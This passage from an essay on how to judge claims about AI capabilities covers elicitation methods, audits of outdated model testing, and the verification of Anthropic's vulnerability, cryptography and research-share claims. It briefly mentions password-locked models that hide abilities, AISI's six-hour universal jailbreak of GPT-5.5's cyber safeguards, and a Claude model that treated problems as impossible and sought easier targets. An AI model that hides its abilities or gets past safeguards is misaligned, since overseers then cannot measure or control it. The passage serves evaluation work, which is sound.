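Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the result. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers fail to uncover abilities they know the model has, their negative results on other models deserve less trust.

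METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. Following them also takes a lot of work, and no procedure can rule out that a technique discovered later will elicit the capability. For dangerous capabilities, METR (2024) therefore suggests adding a safety margin for future improvements in elicitation.

A negative claim is much easier to defend if it states how the model was tested and how often it failed. Evidence can support the claim that "the model failed all 100 attempts with these tools, and raising the token limit tenfold made no difference," but it can almost never support the claim that "AI cannot do this."

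### The Frontier Lag audit

Academic papers often make the broader claim, and often about models that have already been surpassed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidate records they found, 18,574 met their criteria, mainly that the paper tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to read and classify the papers, and checked its judgments against a sample they had coded themselves.

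For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model tested with the best model available at the time of the test, using their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about 4 points per year of publication. The best available model's score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress.

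Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts (95% interval 47.3 to 57.9 percent) drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. The odds of such a generalisation rose by 23 percent a year. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 percent of the full texts that could be analysed disclosed whether that mode was switched on.

The gap remained positive under every assumption tested, but its size is less certain. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave a test date, and for the other papers Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Researchers who record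 their test dates may be more careful in choosing models, so this figure may not apply to the other papers.

Errors also arise because many papers identify the model only as "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median to 9.01. The search also missed papers whose titles lacked the right keywords, perhaps 40 percent of them in two relevant subject areas.

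Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change if the tests used a better model. They also did not find that critics of AI choose especially weak models. In a preregistered test, they expected papers with negative findings to show larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so they could not reject the hypothesis of no difference.

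Results from older models are weaker evidence that AI cannot do something than that it can. A newer model can usually do what an older one could, and developers work to remove their models' failures. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite.

To make papers easier to interpret, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It asks researchers to report:

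- the exact model version, how they accessed it, and when they tested it;
- why they chose that model, whether their claim concerns the frontier or a particular class of product, and what they compared the model with;
- the reasoning mode and effort, tools, surrounding software and prompts;
- the sampling settings and number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject papers that omit the model version, the scope of the claim or the reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The test date is not among the three, which is odd given how much uncertainty missing dates added to their own results. A separate specification of the checklist requires the date, and they acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two versions.

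### Bowman's case against underclaiming

An underclaim understates what the evidence shows a model can do. In 2021, before ChatGPT, many researchers saw exaggeration as the main problem in their field. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that the opposite error was also dangerous.

**Researchers were making the best models look weaker than they were.** Bowman's main evidence was that researchers cited old results. A 2017 study had shown that misleading sentences could confuse models on a reading test, and the best model scored 39 on one version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers still cited the 2017 study as evidence about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. Other researchers quoted low scores on tests built entirely from questions that a particular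 model had got wrong, which guarantees that model a score of zero however capable it is.

Researchers who understate what AI can do lose credibility. A company that sees a model working well has little reason to believe researchers who say the model does not understand language. The company may then also ignore their accurate warnings, such as a warning that the model is biased against some job applicants.

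**Society needs time to prepare for more capable models.** Bowman expected models to improve over the coming decades, with large effects on work, education and surveillance, and thought that catastrophic risks deserved serious attention. People would struggle to prepare if they misunderstood what models could already do.

Claims that AI cannot do something should meet the same standard of evidence as claims that it can. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should specify what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

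The main counterargument is that hype does more harm. A hospital or employer that believes an exaggerated claim may let an unreliable model make important decisions, while one that believes an underclaim may only miss out on a useful tool. Companies also have much larger audiences than academics. Bowman accepted that hype was harmful, and probably worst in corporate publicity and the media, but argued that better testing and more careful writing would reduce both exaggerated claims and underclaims.

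Later evidence supports the first step of Bowman's argument. The Frontier Lag audit covers far more papers than Bowman's sample and finds a gap that is still growing, although it does not show that researchers favour negative conclusions. Models have also improved fast enough to make old failures misleading. AISI reported in 2025 that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023.

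The step about credibility has much less support. Bowman gave a plausible account of how companies would react but did not measure their reactions, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not study how readers use the papers they audited. Hype also continues. In 2025, for example, Meta used a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. None of this evidence establishes which error does more damage, but Bowman's rule applies either way. A researcher who wrote in 2023 that "current models fail at hour-long software tasks" would have been roughly right, and naming the models would have kept the sentence true after better ones were released.

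## Claims whose evidence is not fully public

Sometimes a developer cannot or will not publish the evidence behind a claim. The evidence may contain trade secrets, hazardous details, or users' private conversations with a chatbot, or publishing it may create a security risk. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to crash or take over software. It withheld the details of more than 99 percent of them because nobody had fixed them yet.

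All of these can be good reasons, but a developer with weak evidence could give them too. Readers can look for other grounds to believe the claim, but those grounds establish very different things.

| Form of checking | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A formal statement is true | Whether the statement matches the public claim |
| Independent reproduction | Someone else gets the same result | How the developer first got it |
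| Expert panel | What specialists think the result means | Anything the panel did not see |
| Third-party testing with access | How one version behaved under the tester's conditions | Other versions and better elicitation |
| Cryptographic commitment | The developer had a certain file at a certain time | Whether the file's contents are true |
| Developer's word | The developer is willing to risk its reputation | Almost everything else |

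### A proof and a reproduction

A computer-checked proof requires the least trust. On 31 July 2026 a researcher named Simon published a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have undermined ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for encryption and digital signatures that are meant to withstand quantum computers. On 15 August Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry refuted it with a computer-checked proof that it could not be both correct and fast enough to matter, according to the security company Keyfactor. A reader would still have to check that the formal statement described Simon's algorithm.

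Independent reproduction works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the internet's traffic. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind them without explanation, and some people suspected a back door. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could explain five of the seeds.

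An internal Claude model worked out how the seeds were generated in under half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). It compared the seeds with 34 possible combinations of 1990s random number generators. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. This would happen by chance only once in 5,810 cases, but it was not conclusive because the model had tried so many combinations. The model then ran the generator backwards and recovered its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

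Anyone can run the same generator from one of those times and check whether it produces the published seed. Each seed has 40 hexadecimal digits, so a chance match is practically impossible. Valsorda repeated the process and confirmed the result, according to ynet's *תעלומה בת 25 שנה נפתרה בחצי שעה*.

Valsorda's reproduction establishes where the five seeds came from, which makes a back door much less likely but does not rule one out. Anthropic could not explain a sixth seed or how the agency chose certain other points on the curves. Valsorda also had no way to confirm two claims for which Anthropic is the only source: that the model took half an hour, and that the Anthropic employee who set the task gave it no hints.

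### The panel on Anthropic's lattice findings

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography based on findings by an internal Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) that the proofs are machine-checked. A proof checker can confirm a theorem about how the resources an attack needs grow with the size of the problem, but not what the theorem means for encryption in use today.

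According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that at real-world sizes the new attack would take far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the computing power required as a number with at least 302 digits.

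An Anthropic engineer said the panel was independent of the company. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some of the panel's members were among them. The panel could hardly have published a careful assessment on the day of release without early access. Readers don't have to rely on the panel alone, because the papers are public and other cryptographers can dispute its conclusions.

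Anthropic said it had tried to turn the attack into a practical threat and could not. That statement is harder to assess, because a claim that something cannot be done is only as strong as the attempts behind it. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that AI developers will need to share what they tried, what resisted, and how much effort they put into each attempt.

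The delay before publication did some harm. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that rumours of a breakthrough spread for days, and that Elon Musk repeated a false claim that AI researchers had broken RSA-2048, which protects banks. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Anthropic could probably have prevented much of the alarm by announcing early which systems were unaffected, without revealing any of the mathematics.

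### Committing to evidence before publishing it

Anthropic could not publish most of the Mythos vulnerabilities without helping attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, acknowledged that this made some of the company's claims difficult to verify. They therefore published 15 cryptographic commitments, which work as follows:

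1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw, or a program that exploits it, and keeps the file secret.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3, a public function that turns any file into a short string called a hash, and publishes the hash.
3. After the software's maintainers have had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the file.
4. Anyone can run SHA-3 on the file. If the result matches the hash, Anthropic had exactly that file when it published the hash.

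Nobody can feasibly recover one of Anthropic's files from its hash or construct a different file with the same hash, so attackers learn nothing useful and Anthropic cannot change its evidence later without detection. Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw exists, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could even be empty. Once a file is public, experts can check the flaw, but the hash does not show which model found it or how much people helped.

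Someone could publish hashes of many claims and later reveal only the claims that turned out well. Anthropic has started a public ledger of hashes and promises in *About this dashboard* (2026) never to remove one, even if it withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore count the claims that were withdrawn or never revealed.

The ledger's dates are less reliable. Anthropic (2026) explains on the dashboard that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or listed the hash. To prove when a hash appeared, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

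### What outsiders counted afterwards

In April, Anthropic supported its claim of thousands of serious vulnerabilities with a few named flaws, the hashes, and an extrapolation. Security contractors it had hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

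That agreement rate may not apply to all the findings, because Anthropic sent the most severe ones to the reviewers first. This is a bigger problem than sampling error, since the 95% interval for the rate is about 84 to 93 percent.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has tried to check the claim independently. In April its researcher Patrick Garrity searched the CVE register, a public list of known vulnerabilities, and found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers or their associates, according to Xakep's *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026). Only one was directly linked to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives other organisations access to Mythos. The count was weak evidence against the claim, because most of the flaws were still secret.

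More figures became available from May, when Anthropic launched its dashboard. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). They cover open-source software, whose code is public, and include findings by other Claude models.

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
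| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much lower number of fixes, 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, reconciled the two figures. Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whereas VulnCheck counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed". VulnCheck also concluded that fixing had almost stopped, since its count had risen by only 15 in two months. But that count omits about two-thirds of known patches, so it is a poor measure of how quickly flaws are being fixed.

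The patch rate also depends on the denominator. The 629 patches are 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers, but only 1.7 percent of all candidates. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced, before anyone reviews it. Maintainers cannot be expected to fix flaws they haven't heard about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) wrongly described 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 percent of 5,276 valid ledger entries. They are 92 percent of those entries and 13 percent of all candidates.

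Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent is based on a review by outside security firms of 6,376 candidates, 17 percent of the total. The firms judged 6,009 to be real flaws, including some that someone else had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate does not cover the 3,225 findings, well over half of those reported, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

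Results can be much worse without review. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Severity ratings are also in doubt more generally. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers may rate flaws as less severe because they know how people use their software, or they may have reasons to play them down.

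Together, the later figures confirm that Anthropic's models found thousands of real flaws, but they give weaker support to the claim that thousands were serious. The figures are also incomplete, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can use Mythos to find flaws in their own software and fix them without telling anyone.

Anthropic also claimed that Mythos was far ahead of other models. Vidoc Security tried to reproduce five of the patched cases with publicly available models. At least one model fully reproduced three of them, and the models got partial results on the other two. But Vidoc already knew that each program contained a flaw, which makes the search easier. Carlini and colleagues had also claimed that Mythos's largest advantage was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. In their Firefox test, Mythos produced working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus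 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts.

### Who guided the work, and who had the idea first

A confirmed result can still come with a misleading account of how it was produced. Anthropic said its Mythos model had autonomously found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher credited with the find, later explained that he had written the software that ran the search and prepared a FreeBSD system for it. The model may well have worked alone from that point, but readers need to know what people did beforehand to judge the claim of autonomy.

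Publishing the prompts helps show how much a result depended on people. Anthropic published the prompts for two other cryptographic results in July, and Willison (2026) reprinted several of them. They show that researchers urged the model to continue, because it tended to treat the problem as impossible, and refused to let it switch to easier targets. The model needed people's persistence and their judgment about what was worth publishing.

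In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported the resulting dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

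Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If both statements are true, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents through training or through the biology team. Two groups searching the same public databases can also make the same discovery independently.

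Laboratory work could establish what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October, but it could not settle the dispute. For that, an outsider would need different records:

- the prompts and instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents, to see how far they directed the search;
- the company's training and access records, to test its reply;
- dated drafts from Copenhagen, to establish what the team knew and when.

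Privacy is only a partial obstacle, because the Copenhagen team could agree to release its own conversations. If the team had published a hash of its draft before Anthropic's announcement, it could now prove that it had the finding first, but not that anyone had used it.

### Anthropic's 26 percent estimate

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic defined "led" itself and used its own models to rate the work.

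Anthropic had a reason to try such a measure. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further progress. Ratings of real work do not have that limit, but they depend on how the company divides the work into tasks. If Claude leads 60 one-hour tasks and people lead 40 ten-hour tasks, Claude leads 60 percent of the tasks but 13 percent of the hours.

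The raters may also make mistakes. Let *t* be the true share of work that Claude led, *m* the share of that work that the raters miss, and *f* the share of human-led work that they wrongly credit to Claude. Then:

reported share = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

If Claude led very little of the work in February, *f* was about 1 percent or less that month, because a higher rate would have pushed the reported share above 1 percent. If *f* was still 1 percent in August and the raters missed a fifth of the work Claude led, the true share was about 32 percent. But people and models may have been working together more closely by August, which would make it harder to tell who led. If *f* had risen to 10 percent and the raters missed nothing, the true share was about 18 percent. In either case, Claude's share would have grown considerably if Anthropic used the same method in both months.

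Outsiders could test the estimate if Anthropic published its rating instructions and let independent researchers rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' answers. The amount of disagreement between the researchers and the models would give estimates of *m* and *f*. Anthropic could redact trade secrets from the sample, but it should not choose which items to include. A rival company's model could rate the same sample to check whether Claude models rate Claude too favorably.

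### Limits on third-party testing

Outside testers who are given access to an AI system may still be unable to verify its final safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, the UK's AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final configuration, so its findings applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

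The result is still informative, because a success in six hours shows that the earlier safeguards were weak. Finding nothing in that time would have shown much less. Transformer adds that OpenAI had no obligation to follow AISI's advice.

Testers also depend on developers for information, as METR did in its study of Anthropic, and sometimes for money, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Anthropic hired the six security firms that review its models' findings. The maintainers' lower severity ratings are a reason to want some reviewers whom Anthropic did not choose, though payment does not make the firms' judgments wrong, and few firms would review thousands of findings for free.

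Developers' voluntary disclosure has not made up for these limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about their general-purpose AI models. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 between its two latest editions, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. The drop does not prove that any one developer became less open, because the average can also fall when the index adds secretive companies or stricter criteria. But an average of 40 does mean that, by the index's current criteria, the typical company does not disclose most of what outsiders want to know.

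## Whether to publish an estimate that cannot be fully defended

When a developer keeps a figure secret, an outsider who has made a rough estimate has to decide whether to publish it. A strict rule would allow only estimates that can be fully defended. How reasonable that rule is depends on what "fully defended" means.

### Three meanings of "fully defended"

The phrase can mean any of the following:

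- The author knows that the number is right.
- The method, inputs and error range withstand criticism.
- Outsiders can reproduce the number.

Requiring authors to know that a number is right before they publish it would rule out nearly all third-party estimates. An estimator usually learns the true figure only if the developer releases it, and the estimate is no longer needed then. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's later training would have failed this test, although it was accurate enough to calculate the model's total training cost.

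An estimate can withstand criticism even if it turns out to be wrong. Epoch AI explained every input to its R1 estimate and named the weakest one, so readers knew where an error was most likely. Someone with poor information can also give a wider range, as long as they can justify both ends.

A reproducible estimate can still be wrong, because anyone who runs faulty code on the same data will get the same faulty answer. McCandlish's statement about Claude's training compute is probably right, even though outsiders cannot reproduce it.

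Outside estimators have little control over whether they ever learn the true figure, but they can make sure that their reasoning is sound and that others can repeat their calculations. Those are therefore fairer standards for judging their work.

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding a rough estimate has three premises: readers will drop the caveats, corrections will reach fewer people than the original number, and the author will lose credibility that would help with later, better-supported claims. If all three are true, the author should wait for better evidence.

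Readers' habit of dropping caveats is a better argument for putting the range next to the number than for withholding both. Readers dropped the caveat on DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3, but it was easy to lose because it was separate from the number. They can also shorten "between 3 and 29 trillion" to a single figure, but they have to choose which figure to use.

Authors may leave out the range because they expect readers to trust an uncertain number less. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers do. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a numerical range or a statement in words that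 the number was uncertain.

People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. A small loss of trust may be appropriate, because readers should rely less on an uncertain number.

These results may not fully apply to AI estimates. Official statistics usually have much narrower ranges than estimates of a model's undisclosed size, where the top of the range can be 30 times the bottom. The experiments also measured whether readers trusted a number that came with a range, not whether they would include the range when they repeated it.

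Some evidence, such as the outdated citations that Bowman found, suggests that corrections spread less widely than the original claims. How much this matters depends on where the estimate appears. The owner of an online database can replace a wrong entry so that later readers see the new number, but cannot replace the copies in news stories, slides and other people's papers.

The premise about credibility has less support. The small effects that van der Bles and colleagues found suggest that authors lose little credibility by admitting uncertainty. They probably risk more by giving a precise number that turns out to be wrong, since they would not have to retract a range that contained the true value.

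These premises give good reasons not to publish an estimate without a range, but much weaker reasons to withhold one whose author has worked out a range and displays it prominently.

### The case for publishing

One argument for publishing is that people will make decisions with or without the estimate. A regulator has to choose which developers to question, even if nobody knows exactly how much compute they used. Epoch AI's uncertain estimate for Claude 3 Opus would be a poor basis for a penalty, but enough reason to ask Anthropic for its records. The argument fails when an estimate is too vague to affect any decision.

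Another argument for publishing is that worse numbers will otherwise fill the gap. Without a reliable compute estimate for Mythos, for example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* could offer only Greenblatt's speculation. But a rough estimate can itself be one of the worse numbers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic needed to train Claude. A new estimate therefore helps only if it is better than those already in circulation, so its author should compare them.

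Publishing also gives critics something specific to examine. If an analyst privately assumes that a model has two trillion parameters and builds a forecast on that assumption, nobody else can correct it if it is wrong. Once the assumption is public, the developer or a rival estimator can respond, as McCandlish did. An author can get some of this benefit by showing a draft to a few colleagues, who would probably catch the most obvious errors but are less likely to catch those that take many hours to find.

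The best argument against allowing outsiders to publish only numbers they know to be right is that a developer could prevent any estimate of its models by releasing nothing. The most secretive companies would then get the most protection. If the rule were instead that estimates must withstand criticism, a developer's silence would widen the estimated range, but outsiders could still publish it.

Estimators can blame a developer's secrecy only for the uncertainty it causes, not for their own mistakes in handling data they already have. Both kinds of error affected a 2026 attempt to estimate the size of GPT-5.5.

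### How many parameters does GPT-5.5 have?

OpenAI has not published GPT-5.5's parameter count. The usual way to estimate a model's undisclosed size is to work backwards from its price and speed, but the answer depends on guesses about the hardware and can easily be off by a factor of two. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, instead estimated size from how many obscure facts a model has stored. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened the way it can work out an arithmetic problem, so it has to store the year. Larger models have room for more such facts.

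Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The hardest include the research fields of computer scientists whom few people cite. Li gave the questions to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count, and fitted a line relating their scores to their size. The version published in April 2026 used 89 open-weight models and gave this formula:

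score = 0.132 + 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Applied to GPT-5.5, the formula gave 9.7 trillion parameters, which corresponds to a score of about 0.718. Because the formula contains a logarithm, a score only 0.05 higher would have more than doubled the estimate. The estimate also depended on the line continuing unchanged to six times the size of the largest open-weight model in the sample, which had 1.6 trillion parameters.

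The number spread on Twitter. The paper gave a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion, but what circulated was the 9.7 trillion.

Li had released the code and questions, so Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan could rerun the analysis. They reproduced Li's results and then found two serious problems.

According to the paper, negative tier scores stayed negative, but the code replaced them with zero. A model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier because Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Suppose a small model gets 10 of a tier's 200 questions right and 110 wrong, and declines to answer the rest. Its score for the tier should be (10 − 110)/200, or −0.5.

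The zero minimum made the small models look better and the line relating score to size too flat. A tenfold increase in size appeared to add about 15 points to the score, compared with about 28 after the correction. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions, or about 9 percent, as ambiguous or wrong, most of them hard. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by more than one well-cited person. Another question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, had an outdated answer.

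Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan did not endorse this number either. They presented it as evidence that the method was too sensitive to the researcher's choices to be reliable.

Each team's best guess lies outside the other's 90% interval. This is possible because both intervals allow for the scatter of known models around a line, but neither allows for uncertainty about how to score the answers. For this reason, an interval calculated within one version of a method will often be too narrow.

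Sturgeon and Chan's corrections may not improve the method in every respect. Without the zero minimum, the line fits the open-weight models less well, and one commenter objected that the change made the method worse at predicting known sizes. The corrected method did better on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters. Its estimate was 0.68 trillion, compared with 3.1 trillion from the original method. But Li had used Kimi K2.5 to sort the questions by difficulty, which makes it a poor test case.

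**Li's reply.** Li accepted the criticism and reran the analysis under 12 combinations of settings. These varied the penalty for a wrong answer, the zero minimum, and whether the line used all the open-weight models or only the 37 with a mixture-of-experts design. The estimates for GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters, were:

| Penalty per wrong answer | Zero minimum? | All open-weight models | Mixture-of-experts only |
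|---|---|---|---|
| None | Makes no difference | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Half a point | Yes | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Half a point | No | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| One point | Yes | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| One point | No | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The original settings give 8.8 trillion here instead of the paper's headline figure of 9.7 trillion because the headline figure came from GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode on. The highest estimate in the table is more than five times the lowest. Given this spread, Li concluded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the paper should have reported a range.

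Li drops the penalty in the revised paper, which also makes the zero minimum irrelevant. The revision removes 89 questions, uses 93 open-weight models, and reports uncertainty bands of about a factor of three in either direction. Li tested the method by leaving out each known model in turn and predicting its size. The predictions were within a factor of three for 86 percent of the models, slightly below the 90 percent that a 90% interval should contain.

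The revision describes the uncertainty much better, but it does not settle how large GPT-5.5 is. In Li's table, scoring without a penalty gives 7.6 trillion, about five times Sturgeon and Chan's figure. The new band is no wider than the original paper's interval, although the revision acknowledges that individual estimates still depend on the scoring method. Li treats the result as a lower bound for models trained to refuse many questions, since a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

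Even an exact count would not reveal GPT-5.5's training compute, because Li's method estimates total parameters, not active ones.

Nobody could have found the zero minimum by reading the paper, because the text said the opposite of what the code did. Using the code and AI tools, Sturgeon and Chan each needed only 8 to 10 hours to reproduce the main results, test alternatives and write up their findings. They also confirmed Li's result that open-weight models of a given size have not become better at recalling obscure facts since 2023, although they have improved greatly at other tasks.

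Supporters of early publication can reasonably argue that if Li had waited until the true size of GPT-5.5 was known, the idea might never have been published, and other researchers could not have improved it.

But Li also admitted knowing that the paper was premature when releasing it, after about four days of work with AI agents and no review by anyone else. The tests in the table above required only changing settings in Li's code. Running them first would have barely delayed the paper and would have shown that 9.7 trillion was not a safe headline figure. Li had good reason to publish the method, the questions and the code, but not to present a single number as the answer.

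### Whether developers owe more

A wide range may be the best estimate of a model's training compute that an outsider can make from the available evidence, but a developer that gave the same range would be withholding information. OpenAI, for example, could settle the argument about GPT-5.5's size by disclosing it.

Developers can reply that disclosure helps their competitors. Pachocki said so about OpenAI's loss figures and McCandlish about Anthropic's compute, but both decided that the public interest mattered more. Expecting developers to correct every wrong estimate is also a problem, because a rival could publish a series of guesses and learn the answer from the one that went uncorrected.

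A narrower duty would avoid this. Developers could be expected to support the claims they choose to make, give exact figures in confidence to someone who can check them, and publish at least an upper or lower limit when public debate relies on a number they know to be badly wrong. McCandlish's statement gave such a limit without revealing the exact compute for any model.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

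In November 2026, OpenAI went further by publishing results from an internal test that it had used for years. The test measures perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

This score is the same quantity as the pretraining loss, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results when OpenAI used it on open problems in mathematics. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model used on the mathematics problems.

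Pachocki expected further new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. He also listed four weaknesses of the measure:

- Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores are hard to compare.
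- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and small gains may matter more as models approach it.

According to a note to the post, OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code because it relies on those numbers most. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, used the same test on its MAI-2 Base model and reported a score of 0.819. The two scores are comparable because the companies' models also divide text into tokens the same way. But Microsoft tested its own model, so its result does not confirm OpenAI's figures.

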